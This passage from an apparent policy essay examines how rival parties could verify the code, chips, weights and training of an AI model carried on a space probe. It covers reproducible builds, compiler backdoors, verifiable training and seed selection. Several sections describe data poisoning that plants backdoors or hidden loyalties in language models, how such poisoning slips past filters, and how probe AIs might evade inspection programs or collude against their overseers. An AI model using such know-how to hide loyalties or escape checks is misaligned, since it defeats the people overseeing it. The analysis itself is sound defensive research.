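Matching the weights takes fewer steps than matching the code because weights don't need to be compiled. The parties only have to check that the file on the probe has the same hash as the file the auditors tested. At a gigabyte per second, hashing a terabyte takes about 17 minutes. But a match doesn't show whether the weights came from the training the builder describes. That is harder to check, though repeating the training run could partly settle it.

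### Making every build come out the same

An inspector can compile the approved source code and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the file on the probe. With ordinary tools, the two hashes will probably differ even if everyone is honest. For example, the compiler may have written the date into the file, and a single changed character gives a completely different hash. The inspector can't distinguish this from tampering without examining the contents of both files. The staff of the Huawei centre struggled for years to link executables to source code.

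A *reproducible build* removes the ambiguity. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) defines a build as reproducible if the same versions of the source code and every other input always produce bit-for-bit identical files, on any machine.

Dates are by far the biggest obstacle to reproducing a build exactly. Many tools stamp the current date into the files they make, so Tuesday's build differs from Monday's. The best fix is to leave the date out, since it doesn't show which version of the software was built. Where a file format requires a date, the builders can have every tool use the same one, usually the date of the last change to the source. Executables also tend to record the path of the folder they were built in, and compilers now have options that shorten it to the part that is the same on every machine. An operating system may also list the files in a folder in any order,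 so a build that joins them in that order can vary between machines unless the builders sort the list first.

Builds can also differ because archives store the name of the user who packed them, parallel tasks finish in an unpredictable order, and unused memory holds data left over from earlier work. The builders can use a fixed user name, sort the results and fill the unused memory with zeros. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on the problem, cites a study of 180 randomly chosen software packages that found much the same causes, plus differences in language settings.

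Those packages came from Debian, a free operating system based on Linux whose developers have worked on reproducible builds since 2014. To find causes of mismatches they have missed, they build each package twice under conditions that differ in more than 30 ways. For the second build, they set the clock 18 months ahead, change the computer's name and language, and use a file system that lists files in reverse order. If the two results match, the build probably doesn't depend on any of those conditions.

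The builders of a probe would publish the source code with a record of the exact version of every tool and library. Each party would recreate that environment on its own machines, build the software and hash the result. A party could skip this work and repeat a hash that someone else had announced. To prevent this, the parties can all commit to their hashes before anyone reveals one, as they would when drawing the starting value for constants.

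A single mismatch between the parties' builds should hold up the launch until somebody explains it. Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that when volunteer builders disagree, users might trust the result that more than half of them report. That would be a bad rule here, because six of the ten parties might be allied with the probe's builder. One party could delay the launch by reporting a false hash, but the others could ask it to repeat the build in front of witnesses. They could also use diffoscope, a tool that unpacks two files layer by layer and shows where they differ.

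Some projects already do something similar. In June, the monthly report Reproducible Builds (2026) described a demonstration in which a Debian computer installs a package only after enough independent rebuilders have confirmed it. It also described DevGuard, a security project that builds its software on both GitHub's commercial servers and a German government platform, then compares the hashes. Two rival states could likewise each build the probe's software on their own computers and compare the hashes.

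### How much software passes

In June 2026, 36,485 packages in the next version of Debian, or 95.4%, passed the double-build test on the most common type of processor, according to Reproducible Builds. Another 1,256, or 3.3%, produced different results, and most of the rest failed to build. On arm64, another type of processor, Reproducible Builds counted 95.1% at the end of May. The share was already above 95% in 2021, when Debian had a little over 30,000 packages, so the last few per cent seem hard to fix. If a probe used a thousand packages and 3.3% of them differed, the parties would have 33 mismatches to explain.

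Gevers (2026) announced in May, in *bits from the release team*, that Debian had begun to block new packages that nobody can reproduce and updates that make an existing package unreproducible. In a follow-up message, Gevers allowed for exceptions and explained that the rule relies on an easier test, which recreates the recorded build conditions rather than varying them and checks whether the result matches the file that Debian ships. The parties to a probe also need to know whether a rebuild matches the software being launched. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* put the pass rate at over 98%, although its count of 23,728 packages may leave out some kinds.

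Other software does much worse, including the kind that AI developers use most. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised a study of 12,180 popular releases in the programming language Python. Two automatic tools rebuilt them, and only 15.4% of one tool's results and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published files. The researchers then wrote a program that strips out differences classed as harmless. Among rebuilds that started from equivalent source code, it accepted 60.2% of the first tool's and 78.9% of the second's. This may be good enough for a phone app, but the parties to a probe would have to trust the program's definition of "harmless", so they should insist on identical files.

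Reproducibility also fades with time. Another study in the July summary tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps, the oldest from 2018, that had all been reproducible when published. It could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those came out identical, so about 78% of the total were still reproducible. Missing components caused three-quarters of the failed builds. A probe could easily take decades to design and finance, so the parties should each store a copy of every tool and library from the first day. They will also need the copies after launch if an accusation against a builder leads to a new inspection.

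### Why the package must match the public source

Independent rebuilds don't help if everyone starts from the wrong source. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test computer took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz Utils, a compression tool that almost every version of Linux includes, and found a backdoor in its two latest releases. A contributor had published both after spending more than two years earning trust within the project.

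Developers of free software usually keep their source code in a public repository, where anyone can see each change. They then bundle a version of it into a release package, which most Linux distributions build from. The xz packages contained a build script that was not in the public repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed it. The script added a backdoor to the software during compilation. Ten people could each have built the package on a clean machine and got files with matching hashes and the same backdoor. A research team quoted in the June report from Reproducible Builds says more generally that a rebuild may repeat a compromised build without anyone noticing.

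Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but packages often contain files that the repository lacks, and nearly all of them are harmless. Even finding the right version to compare with can be difficult. One study in the July summary covered 2,984 popular Python packages. The usual method, which relies on version labels, found the matching point in the repository for 85% of them. To check the rest, auditors would have had to search more than 10.3 million recorded changes. The study's method, which compares file contents instead, cut that number to under 65,000.

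A probe's builders can avoid this problem by not using separate packages. Every party would build directly from the files whose hashes it checked before the review and generate any additional files itself.

Freund's discovery also depended a good deal on luck, because the backdoor happened to slow down the computer of someone curious enough to investigate a half-second delay. The parties to a probe won't have millions of users trying out the system before launch.

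### A compiler can add what no source file contains

The parties could read every line of source code, build from exactly those lines, get ten matching hashes and still have the wrong executable if the compiler is corrupted. Most compilers are written in the language they translate, so an older version has to translate each new one. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, pointed out that a corrupted compiler can give a program behaviour that isn't in its source code. It can also pass this ability on to the next version of itself, even if that version's source code is clean. Thompson concluded that no amount of studying source code can make untrusted code safe.

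*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) credits the first public description of the corrupted-compiler attack to Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who examined the security of the Multics operating system. Thompson demonstrated the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and the group never detected it. If all ten parties build the probe's software with the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted file.

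*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a check that the programmer Henry Spencer had sketched online in 1998. It requires a second compiler, *T*, that is independent of the suspect one, *A*. Here *s* is the source code that supposedly produced *A*, and *c*(*s*, *X*) is the file produced by compiling *s* with compiler *X*.

The inspectors begin with a control. They compile *s* with *A* itself and confirm that the result is *A* again. Both an honest compiler and a corrupted one can pass this, but if *A* can't reproduce itself, there is no point in going on. They then compile the source twice more:

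*B* = *c*(*s*, *T*)

*C* = *c*(*s*, *B*)

Finally, they compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

*B* will not match *A*, because *T* and *A* choose different machine instructions for the same source code. But if *T* compiled *s* correctly, *B* still behaves as *s* prescribes. When *B* compiles *s*, its output *C* is therefore exactly the file that *s* should produce. If *A* has not been tampered with, it is the same file, so *C* and *A* match. If *A* contains something extra, *C* lacks it, because the addition is not in *s* and *T* does not insert it. If an older compiler produced *A*, the inspectors first compile the older compiler's source code with *T*, then use the result to compile *s*.

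Wheeler gave a formal proof that, under certain assumptions, a match means the executable corresponds to its source code. He tried the method on four compilers: a small one for the language C, a small one for Lisp, a deliberately corrupted version of the Lisp one, and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. He and a colleague failed many times before they got it to work for GCC. In the small C compiler, he found an ordinary defect in how it handled certain 8-bit numbers, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove sabotage.

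*T* can be very slow, and it can even be malicious as long as that doesn't affect this one result. Parties who trust *T* may still be unable to use it for everything, because it may be too slow or may not support the probe's processor. Ten rivals would also have trouble agreeing on a single compiler to trust. With Wheeler's method, each party can pick its own *T* and test the same *A*. A corrupted *A* passes all ten tests only if all ten second compilers insert the same corruption. Some parties could use a compiler written decades before the mission, by people who could hardly have anticipated the probe.

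The match also depends on the computer that runs the test. Wheeler says that an executable corresponds to its source if it always behaves as the source specifies when the execution environment behaves correctly. A faulty or rigged processor could make the result wrong, so the parties should run the test on different kinds of machine. They also have to read *s*, because a privilege written openly in the compiler's source code will appear in both *A* and *C*, and comparing them won't reveal it.

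### Starting from a program small enough to read

Wheeler's method needs a suitable second compiler. If the parties doubt every compiler they can find, they can build a new one through a process called *bootstrapping*. They start with an executable small enough for a person to check every byte, use it to build a slightly more capable program from readable source code, and repeat this with each new program until they have a modern compiler.

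GNU Guix, a project that distributes free software, announced such a chain in 2023. It starts with a 357-byte program, from which more than 22,000 packages descend. That program only converts pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Written in hexadecimal, it is 714 digits long and fits easily on one page. One can use it to build a converter that also handles labels, then a simple assembler, a minimal C compiler, an old version of GCC, and eventually a current one.

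A team from each party could check the starting program by hand in a few days, without relying on anyone else's software. The rest of the chain would take much more work, because somebody has to read the source code at every stage. Guix also still uses a ready-made interpreter to direct the builds, and everything runs on an existing operating system. Bootstrapping reduces the software that people have to take on trust, but the last part is hard to remove. The parties can partly compensate by running the chain on different operating systems and machines and comparing the results. They can then use the new compiler as *T*.

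### Getting the right file onto the right chip

Once the parties have the right executable, they still have to make sure that the probe runs it. Some processors can help through *remote attestation*. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, calculates a hash of the software it loads there, and signs the hash with a key stored in the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can check the signature from a distance. Cloud companies use this method to assure customers that nobody has replaced the software that handles their data.

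The signed hash is only useful if somebody can connect it to source code. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to make that connection for 115 applications of the technology. For 88, the developers had not published both the source code and a reference to compare it with. Wilde and colleagues compiled 25 of the remaining 27 but reproduced the hash for only ten, three of which needed information that wasn't public. Of the twelve developers they interviewed, ten gave reproducibility no priority or had never considered it. Some had put secret data inside the protected software, so nobody outside the project could have rebuilt it.

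Most of the technical obstacles that Wilde and colleagues found were familiar, such as dates and file order, and a probe's builders could remove them. They also found that developers often build on components from other suppliers, any of which can change the final hash. A probe with ten builders would have this problem constantly unless one agreed procedure covered the whole system. The signature is also a weak point. In 2025, several research groups showed that people with physical access to a server could extract the signing keys of current chips or otherwise defeat the protection. A probe's builder has that access, so the other parties shouldn't rely on a chip's signed report about itself.

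Checking the chip directly is harder. A modern processor has billions of transistors in many layers, and inspectors have to grind the layers away to photograph them all. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), one group introduced 40 small discrepancies between four real chips and their design files, and another group looked for them by using software to compare electron microscope images with the files. The second group found 37, and the three it missed were all in the chip with the smallest features. Today's most advanced chips have much smaller features than any of the four, so inspectors might do worse on them. A probe could use older chips with larger features, at least for the software that guards the mandate, but they would be slower and heavier.

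Inspecting a chip destroys it, so inspectors examine a random sample instead of the chips that will fly. Suppose the parties order 1,000 identical chips, draw 20 by lot for the probe after delivery, and inspect another 200 at random. If the builder tampered with one chip, that chip has a 2% chance of ending up on the probe. Tampering with four makes it more likely that one gets aboard, but also that the inspectors find one. The probability that at least one of the four flies and the inspectors find none is about 4%, the highest for any number of altered chips. Inspecting all 980 spare chips lowers the builder's best chance to 2%. To get it much lower, the parties have to order more chips.

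These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they see and that the builder altered only some of the chips. If the change is in the design, all 1,000 chips will have it and all will match the design files. The parties therefore have to review the chip's design much as they review the source code.

They can protect themselves further by using chips from makers in rival countries. Three different processors run the same software, and the probe acts only when at least two agree. Engineers have long used this kind of redundancy against accidental faults. The Space Shuttle had four computers that ran the same software and a fifth with independently written backup software. With three processors, a single dishonest maker could no longer control the outcome, though two could still collude. Makers may also share a factory or design tools, which would make the protection weaker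 than it seems.

Different processors need different executables, so the parties have to reproduce a separate build for each. Computers also round off long decimal numbers, so the result of a long sum in the AI model can depend slightly on the order of the additions. Two chips that haven't been tampered with could therefore give slightly different outputs. The parties would have to prescribe the order of every calculation, or use whole numbers throughout, so that any disagreement between the chips points to a fault or tampering. The circuit that counts the votes can be very simple, and it should be, because the outcome of every vote depends on it.

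### Seals and the equipment that checks the probe

Somebody could swap a part between the last inspection and the launch. The parties can reduce this risk by never leaving one party alone with the hardware, filming it continuously and putting seals on every cover. A good seal is hard to copy, such as a drop of clear resin full of reflective flakes. Inspectors photograph the random pattern of the flakes and later check the seal against the photograph. But a seal only shows tampering if it is also hard to remove and replace without a trace. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of seal and defeated all of them, mostly with cheap and simple methods. Seals are probably still worth using as one obstacle among several, and the parties should repeat the important checks as close to launch as they can.

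The most important late check is to read the probe's memory and compare its hash with the agreed one. The probe can't be trusted to do this itself, because a rigged computer could report the agreed hash. The inspectors need a separate device to read the memory, but that device may not be trustworthy either. If the builder supplies it, it might display the agreed hash whatever the memory contains. If another party supplies it, the builder will worry that it could copy secrets or alter the memory while connected.

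Arms-control experts have worked on this problem for decades. Before a state dismantles a nuclear warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that the object in the container is a warhead. But its radiation can reveal design secrets. The host doesn't want to share these, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty may forbid sharing them with a state that has no nuclear weapons. The standard proposal is an *information barrier*, a device that measures the radiation and shows only a green or red light. The inspectors have to trust that the light is correct, and the host has to trust that the device reveals nothing else.

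Britain and Norway began to study this together in 2007. For an exercise in Norway in June 2009, they swapped their real roles. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state called Torland, and the British played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The inspectors followed an imaginary warhead through its dismantlement, using seals and records to show that nobody had switched the containers. Radioactive cobalt replaced plutonium, so nobody risked revealing a real secret. The two countries designed the information barrier together, because in a real inspection neither side would have much reason to trust a device from the other.

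Designing a device jointly doesn't show that a particular unit follows the design. The usual remedy is to make several identical units and let the inspectors choose at random which to use in the facility and which to take home and dismantle. The host will probably refuse to let them take the unit they used, because it might have stored something secret. Since the inspectors can't examine that unit, they have to rely on the random choice and on their custody of the unit between choosing it and using it.

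The parties to a probe could use the same approach for their memory reader. Unlike warhead inspectors, they can agree in advance to keep nothing on the probe secret from one another. Each party could then bring its own reader, so long as a jointly built adapter physically prevents writing. The adapter would be much simpler to inspect than a full reader. If the builder insists on keeping its weights or chip designs secret, the parties are in the same position as Torland and Luvania. The British and Norwegian teams could also repeat their exercise and learn from their mistakes, and the parties should do the same with a dummy probe long before launch.

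### Probes that build other probes

All of these checks apply to the probe that leaves the solar system. The kind of nightwatchman probe that Forethought proposes would build others from material at its destination, or supply a copy of itself to every probe the colony launches. After fifty rounds of doubling, one probe would have about 10^15 descendants, and the parties would have inspected only the original.

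Copying the software is the easy part. The parent can read the software and weights directly from the new probe's memory and compare their hashes with those of its own copies. The chance that a random copying error leaves a 256-bit hash unchanged is about 1 in 10^77, which is negligible even across 10^15 copies.

For each copy, the parent probe has to mine material, build a chip factory and make new processors, which may contain faults the original never had. It could follow a procedure that the parties wrote before launch, such as destructively inspecting a random sample of chips and running long test calculations on the rest to see whether their answers match those from its own chips. If one copy in a million still had an undetected fault that mattered, there would be a billion faulty probes among 10^15.

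The parent AI also carries out all of these checks with nobody watching. If it is sound, the checks protect its descendants against accidents and tampering by colonists. But a parent with a hidden loyalty will copy that loyalty into the new probe, and every hash will still match. It could also build a chip that departs from the design and then approve it. To guard against this, each party could put its own independent inspection program on board, and a new probe would need approval from all of them. This might catch some abuses, but the programs would run on computers that the AI maintains and rely on data from sensors that it controls.

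Redesigned successors are the hardest case. Over thousands of years, a probe will probably need to change its design, because a raw material is missing, a part keeps failing, or a rival has built something faster. Once it changes the software, the new version will no longer match the old hash. The probe could carry its source code, several compilers and the 357-byte starting program, and use them to repeat the builds and Wheeler's test on the new version. But no human reviewer would have read the new source code, and a redesigned chip would also need a new review.

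The parties could forbid redesign and accept that their probes may eventually fail or become outdated. They could instead require the probe to send each new design to Earth and wait for the parties to sign its hash, which would take at least twenty years even from a star ten light-years away. A faster option is to send several probes from different builders to the same star and have them inspect one another's successors. This costs more, and it works only if the probes' AIs are independent and don't learn to cooperate against the parties.

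## Retracing how the model was trained

A matching hash shows that the probe carries the weights the auditors tested, but not where those weights came from. Like compiling code, training a neural network turns things people can read, such as documents and training software, into a file they can't. A builder could publish a harmless training recipe and deliver weights made with a different one. The obvious check is to follow the published recipe and see whether it produces the same weights.

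To retrace the training, each party needs everything that affected the result. This includes every training document, in the order the model received them, as well as the training code and its settings. The parties also need the *seed*, a short number from which a computer generates all the random numbers used to set the initial weights and shuffle the documents. They also need to know which chips the builder used, how many, and how the work was divided among them.

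The later rounds of training are harder to share. If people rated the model's answers, they can't be relied on to give exactly the same ratings a year later, so the builder has to record every rating and share the records. If another AI did the rating, the parties need its weights too. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model's own answers become training data, so anyone repeating the training has to reproduce them word for word. If the model searched the web or ran programs while answering, the builder also has to record the results.

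### Why one recipe gives different weights

Even with all of this, two untampered runs will usually produce different weights, mainly because of the same rounding that can make two working chips give different results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it first gets 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

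Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. They split a long sum into thousands of parts, add up the parts at the same time and then combine the results. The order of the additions depends on the type and number of chips, and sometimes on which part finishes first.

Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so small differences can grow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip with the same software and seed. Repeating the training on the same type of chip gave the same result, but the results differed across all three types. They note that such models can be about equally accurate overall and still make very different predictions. Two honestly trained probe AIs might therefore do equally well on every exam but give different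 answers to a question such as who owns an asteroid.

The problem gets worse when developers use numbers with fewer digits to save money. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split a language model across four chips instead of two. This changed 18 times as many of its word predictions with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

Rounding is one of several causes. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that chips from different makers generate different random numbers from the same seed. Some chips also treat extremely small numbers as zero, and standard software may deliver the training documents in a different order if the number of chips changes.

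### Making training repeat exactly

Donaghy and colleagues work at Gensyn, a company that develops ways to share machine-learning work among computers whose owners don't trust one another. They removed each of these causes. Their software adds numbers in the same order and treats the smallest numbers as zero on every machine. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how the chips share the work. It fixes the order of the documents in the same way.

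They used this software to train a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training took about four weeks on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. They published the data, the code, a copy of the weights every 100 steps, and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on a single machine, including an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and check the result bit for bit.

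On the full cluster, training ran about five times slower than with standard software. The team could train on only a tenth of the data that a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B, had received, and their model did worse on most of the same tests. The model is also tiny by current standards, and the published run covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The parties would also have to review the software, because Gensyn describes its arithmetic library as proprietary.

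Donaghy and colleagues suggest that many volunteers could each check a few steps and together cover the whole run. Rival parties would be safer if each repeated the entire run, because otherwise each would have to trust whoever checked the other steps. At the speed Gensyn reports for a small cluster, repeating the run would take almost two and a half years on a single H100, or about three months on ten. Two rival parties could also train the model side by side from the start, compare hashes after every step, and stop within minutes if the hashes differed.

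Rhyner and colleagues found a faster way to get identical results. If the computer in the example kept four digits instead of three, it would get 100.8 whichever way it added the numbers, because it would never need to round. Products of 4-bit numbers are so short that the chip's 32-bit arithmetic can usually add them up without rounding. The software checks whether it did and recalculates the other sums exactly, which takes longer. In training runs of 200 steps, a model with about 8 billion weights was bit-for-bit identical on AMD and Nvidia chips. For the larger inputs they tried, a training step took 12–61% longer than ordinary 4-bit training. This is a big improvement on a factor of five, but 200 steps is a very short run. AMD and Nvidia are also American companies, so some parties would want to see the same result on chips from companies in other countries.

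Suppose an ordinary training run for the probe AI costs $1 billion, and the builder and nine other parties each carry it out once. They would spend $50 billion in total if each run cost five times the usual amount, or $16 billion if each cost 60% more. Parties that trust one another could save money by sharing a repeat run, and they could save more by agreeing to use identical chips arranged in the same way. Rhyner and colleagues list one widely used training system that can repeat a run exactly under those conditions for about 2% extra, although *DASH* (2026) reports that exact repetition can cut training speed by up to 37.9%. But if all the parties use the same type of chip, a fault or a deliberate change in its design could affect all their runs equally.

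Retracing reinforcement learning also requires the model to give the same answers each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, discussed by Willison (2025), found that answers vary mainly because servers process many users' questions together, and the changing number of questions alters how the chips divide up their sums. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab's fix gave identical output in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Another team later cut that loss to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully repeatable reinforcement learning.

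Repeatable answers would make other inspections easier too. If inspectors swap the names of two parties in a dispute and the model's ruling changes, they need to know that the swap caused the change. They also need the model to behave the same on their machines as it will on the probe. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) achieved identical results across three generations of Nvidia chips for one common kind of calculation in language models.

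### Checking a run that the builder has already finished

The builder may have trained the model before the others joined, on chips the others don't own. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a method for such cases, called *proof of learning*. The trainer saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, at regular intervals. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how an auditor would receive the checkpoints, a list of the data used between them, and the internal state of the training software. The auditor picks some of the intervals, repeats the training for each, and compares the result with the checkpoint saved at the end of that interval.

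Because of rounding, the auditor has to accept a result that is close but not exact. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers used this tolerance to get false records accepted. The tolerance is particularly risky for a probe, because a few undisclosed training documents might shift the weights no more than rounding does.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) added a test that needs less computation and can cover every interval. They noticed that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and that the effect then fades. If the records show that the model trained on a certain batch of documents just before the seventh checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict those documents better than the sixth did. The auditor can test this on 1% of the documents without retraining. The test exposed records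 that joined two different runs, and records that listed more data than the model had seen.

This test can't detect extra documents, because the auditor doesn't know which ones to test. A large addition makes the weights move further than usual between checkpoints, so the auditor knows which part of the training to repeat. But Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest addition in a few places and can't yet detect backdoors. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. It could expose a builder who lied about most of the training recipe, but a hidden loyalty might depend on a very small part of it.

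Srivastava and colleagues remove the tolerance instead. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than they need and round after each layer, which usually erases the differences between their chips. Occasionally a result falls almost exactly between two rounded values. If both sides round to whole numbers, for example, the trainer's chip might produce 2.4999 and the auditor's 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor copies it. In the experiments, the auditor had to make only about 20 to 25 such corrections per training step, and the two models came out identical.

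If the auditor's model differs from the builder's, the two sides can quickly find where the difference began. Each has saved a hash of the weights at every checkpoint, so they start by comparing the hashes from halfway through the run. If these match, the disagreement began in the second half. Otherwise, it began in the first. They then halve that part and repeat the comparison. For a run as long as Gensyn's, with a hash for every step, 17 comparisons would identify the first disputed step. A judge could then repeat that step publicly, which would expose an auditor who raised a false alarm as surely as a dishonest builder. One honest auditor is enough to catch a false record, even if all the others are allied with the builder.

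The rounding log leaves the trainer a little influence over the result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer couldn't use this to plant a backdoor of their choice, since they still have to follow the agreed recipe, but leave the full effect for future research. Software like Gensyn's doesn't need a log, so it is the better choice for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

The last method is a *zero-knowledge proof*. The trainer produces a mathematical certificate that the weights came from the promised calculation, and anyone can check it without seeing the data or the weights. This would suit a builder with secrets to protect, but it is by far the slowest method. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. One step of Gensyn's run involves more than a million times as much arithmetic.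 Newer systems are probably faster, but proving the training of a probe AI would require an enormous speedup.

| Method | What the trainer hands over | What the auditor checks | Largest model tried | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning | Checkpoints, data order, state of the training software | Whether repeated intervals end close to the next checkpoint | Image classifiers with tens of millions of weights | 2.78 GB of storage per saved step for a small language model |
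| Choi and colleagues | Data, code, settings, checkpoints | Fit to recent documents, size of weight changes, some repeated intervals | 124 million weights, with some tests at 1 billion | 1.3% of the training cost, plus repeats |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Data, code, seed, rounding log, hashes | Exact match at every checkpoint | 117 million weights | 20–40% more time for the trainer and 30–70% for the auditor |
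| Donaghy and colleagues | Data, code, seed, checkpoints, a hash per step | Exact match at any step | 1.61 billion weights | About five times the training cost |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A certificate | The certificate | 10 million weights, for one step | 22 minutes per step |

For a builder that wants to keep its data secret, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The builder gives the inspectors only hashes of its files and loads the files onto the cluster, which runs the inspectors' tests and reports the results. But the inspectors then can't read the training data themselves, which they would have good reason to want to do for a probe.

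### Drawing the seed together

An exact repeat doesn't show that the builder trained the model only once. The builder could have trained a hundred models, each with a different seed, kept the one whose rulings suited it best, and published that model's seed. The recipe would contain nothing suspicious, and every repeat would match.

Choi and colleagues limit this freedom by calculating the seed from a hash of the training data. Changing a single bit of the data changes the seed, and with it the initial weights and the order of the documents, so a trainer can't tailor documents to an order they already know. But to let developers run several experiments, the formula also includes a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, which leaves about four billion seeds to choose from.

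The parties can keep the builder from choosing the seed by drawing it the same way as the software's constants, with each party committing to a secret number before anyone reveals theirs. Before the draw, they agree on the data, code and settings and publish hashes of them, so nobody can adapt them to the seed.

Suppose three parties need a seed between 0 and 9. They pick 7, 2 and 5, add them up and keep the last digit of 14, so the seed is 4. If the second party picked its number at random, every digit was equally likely, whatever the other two had planned. A real seed would have at least 128 bits. Each party would also add some random digits to its number before hashing it, so that the others couldn't find the number by trying every possibility.

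The last party's refusal to reveal its number matters less here than for constants, because nobody can tell which seed they would prefer without training the model. If the parties have an hour to reveal their numbers and training takes months, a refusal is little more than a nuisance.

The builder could regain its choice of seed by claiming that a run had failed and asking for a new one. Large runs do fail. Gensyn completed its run in seven segments because of engineering problems. Each time, it restarted from a saved checkpoint with the same seed and used the overlapping steps to check that the hashes agreed. The parties should require the same procedure and draw a new seed only if they all agree, based on tests they chose before training began, that the model is unusable.

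### What is in the training data

A successful repeat shows which recipe produced the weights, but not that the recipe is clean. If the data contain documents that teach the model to favour the builder, every party that repeats the training will get the same biased model. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit "does not eliminate biases from the model", but say it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. That seems too optimistic, because nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave from the documents it was trained on, even when the auditor knows exactly what they are.

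No one can read all of a model's training documents. Gensyn's data contain about 332 million documents, which would take one person more than 3,000 working years to read at a minute each. Banerjee and Aarne use 100 trillion tokens as an example for a leading model, which is over 200 times as many tokens as Gensyn's data contain.

Software can filter the data much faster, but it would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, even in a model with 13 billion weights. They calculate that if the same number is enough for a much larger model, a filter that catches 99.9% of malicious documents would still let enough through to plant a backdoor when such documents make up only about three millionths of the data. A stricter filter throws away more good documents, which weakens the model.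 In another experiment they cite, an AI judge failed to remove the planted examples even though the researchers had told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. Banerjee and Aarne leave open whether a few documents scattered through the first stage of training could create a broad loyalty rather than just a simple backdoor. They worry more about the later stages, because developers probably check those data less carefully.

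Since inspectors can't judge every document by its content, they also need to know its origin, or *provenance*. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording each document's web address and date, every change made to it, and which AI model wrote it, if any. Developers should keep several copies on storage that nobody can overwrite, hash them regularly, and require more than one person to approve a change. For a probe, the approvers should come from more than one party. Developers can also plant documents that the filter should catch, to check whether someone has tampered with the filter.

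Banerjee and Aarne would also like developers to save the weights and other details at every training step, but they warn that this would take too much storage. Repeatable training largely solves this problem, because anyone who needs the weights from a particular step can recreate them from the nearest earlier checkpoint. Saving the weights at every step of Gensyn's run would take about 260 terabytes, while a 32-byte hash for each step takes less than three megabytes.

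The parties can also reduce the amount of data they have to judge. They could take most of it from public collections that predate plans for the mission, and let any party reject documents. They should read all the material for the later stages of training, where a few thousand examples can greatly change a model's behaviour. If they find a suspicious batch, they can go back to the checkpoint before it and train once with the batch and once without. Any change to the data will alter the weights somewhat, so they should repeat the comparison with several random seeds before blaming the batch for a difference in behaviour.

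A record of human ratings shows which ruling a rater preferred but can't show whether the rater was honest. The parties could each supply the same number of raters, assign answers to them by lot and replace the parties' names with random labels. Two raters from different parties could judge each answer, and the parties could then look for raters whose disagreements consistently help their own side.

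### AI systems that helped to build the AI

AI systems already help write code at leading AI companies, and they produce a growing share of training data. They may also filter documents and grade the answers of the model being trained. If one of these systems has a hidden loyalty, it could pass that loyalty on to the probe AI without the builder's help or knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne warn that compromised models could do this through the training data they write for their successors.

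The training data may not look suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne describe *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. They say they know of no technique for detecting this. The effect occurs only if both models were developed from the same base model, so the parties could forbid training the probe AI on text from any model that shares its base, provided the records show which model wrote what. This wouldn't protect them from an AI that openly expresses its preference in the text it writes or the grades it gives.

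The situation resembles Thompson's corrupted compiler, but Wheeler's remedy doesn't carry over because it relies on two honest compilers producing programs that behave identically. Two honest AI assistants will write different training examples, so the resulting models will have different weights and behave somewhat differently. The parties could still train one model with each assistant and compare the models' rulings, but they would have to decide how much disagreement is normal.

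Inspectors could also draw up a family tree of the probe AI, showing every model that wrote its training data, graded its answers or contributed to its code. Each of those models had its own training data and helper models, so the tree soon includes systems whose developers kept few records or no longer exist. Web pages also contain a lot of unlabelled AI-written text.

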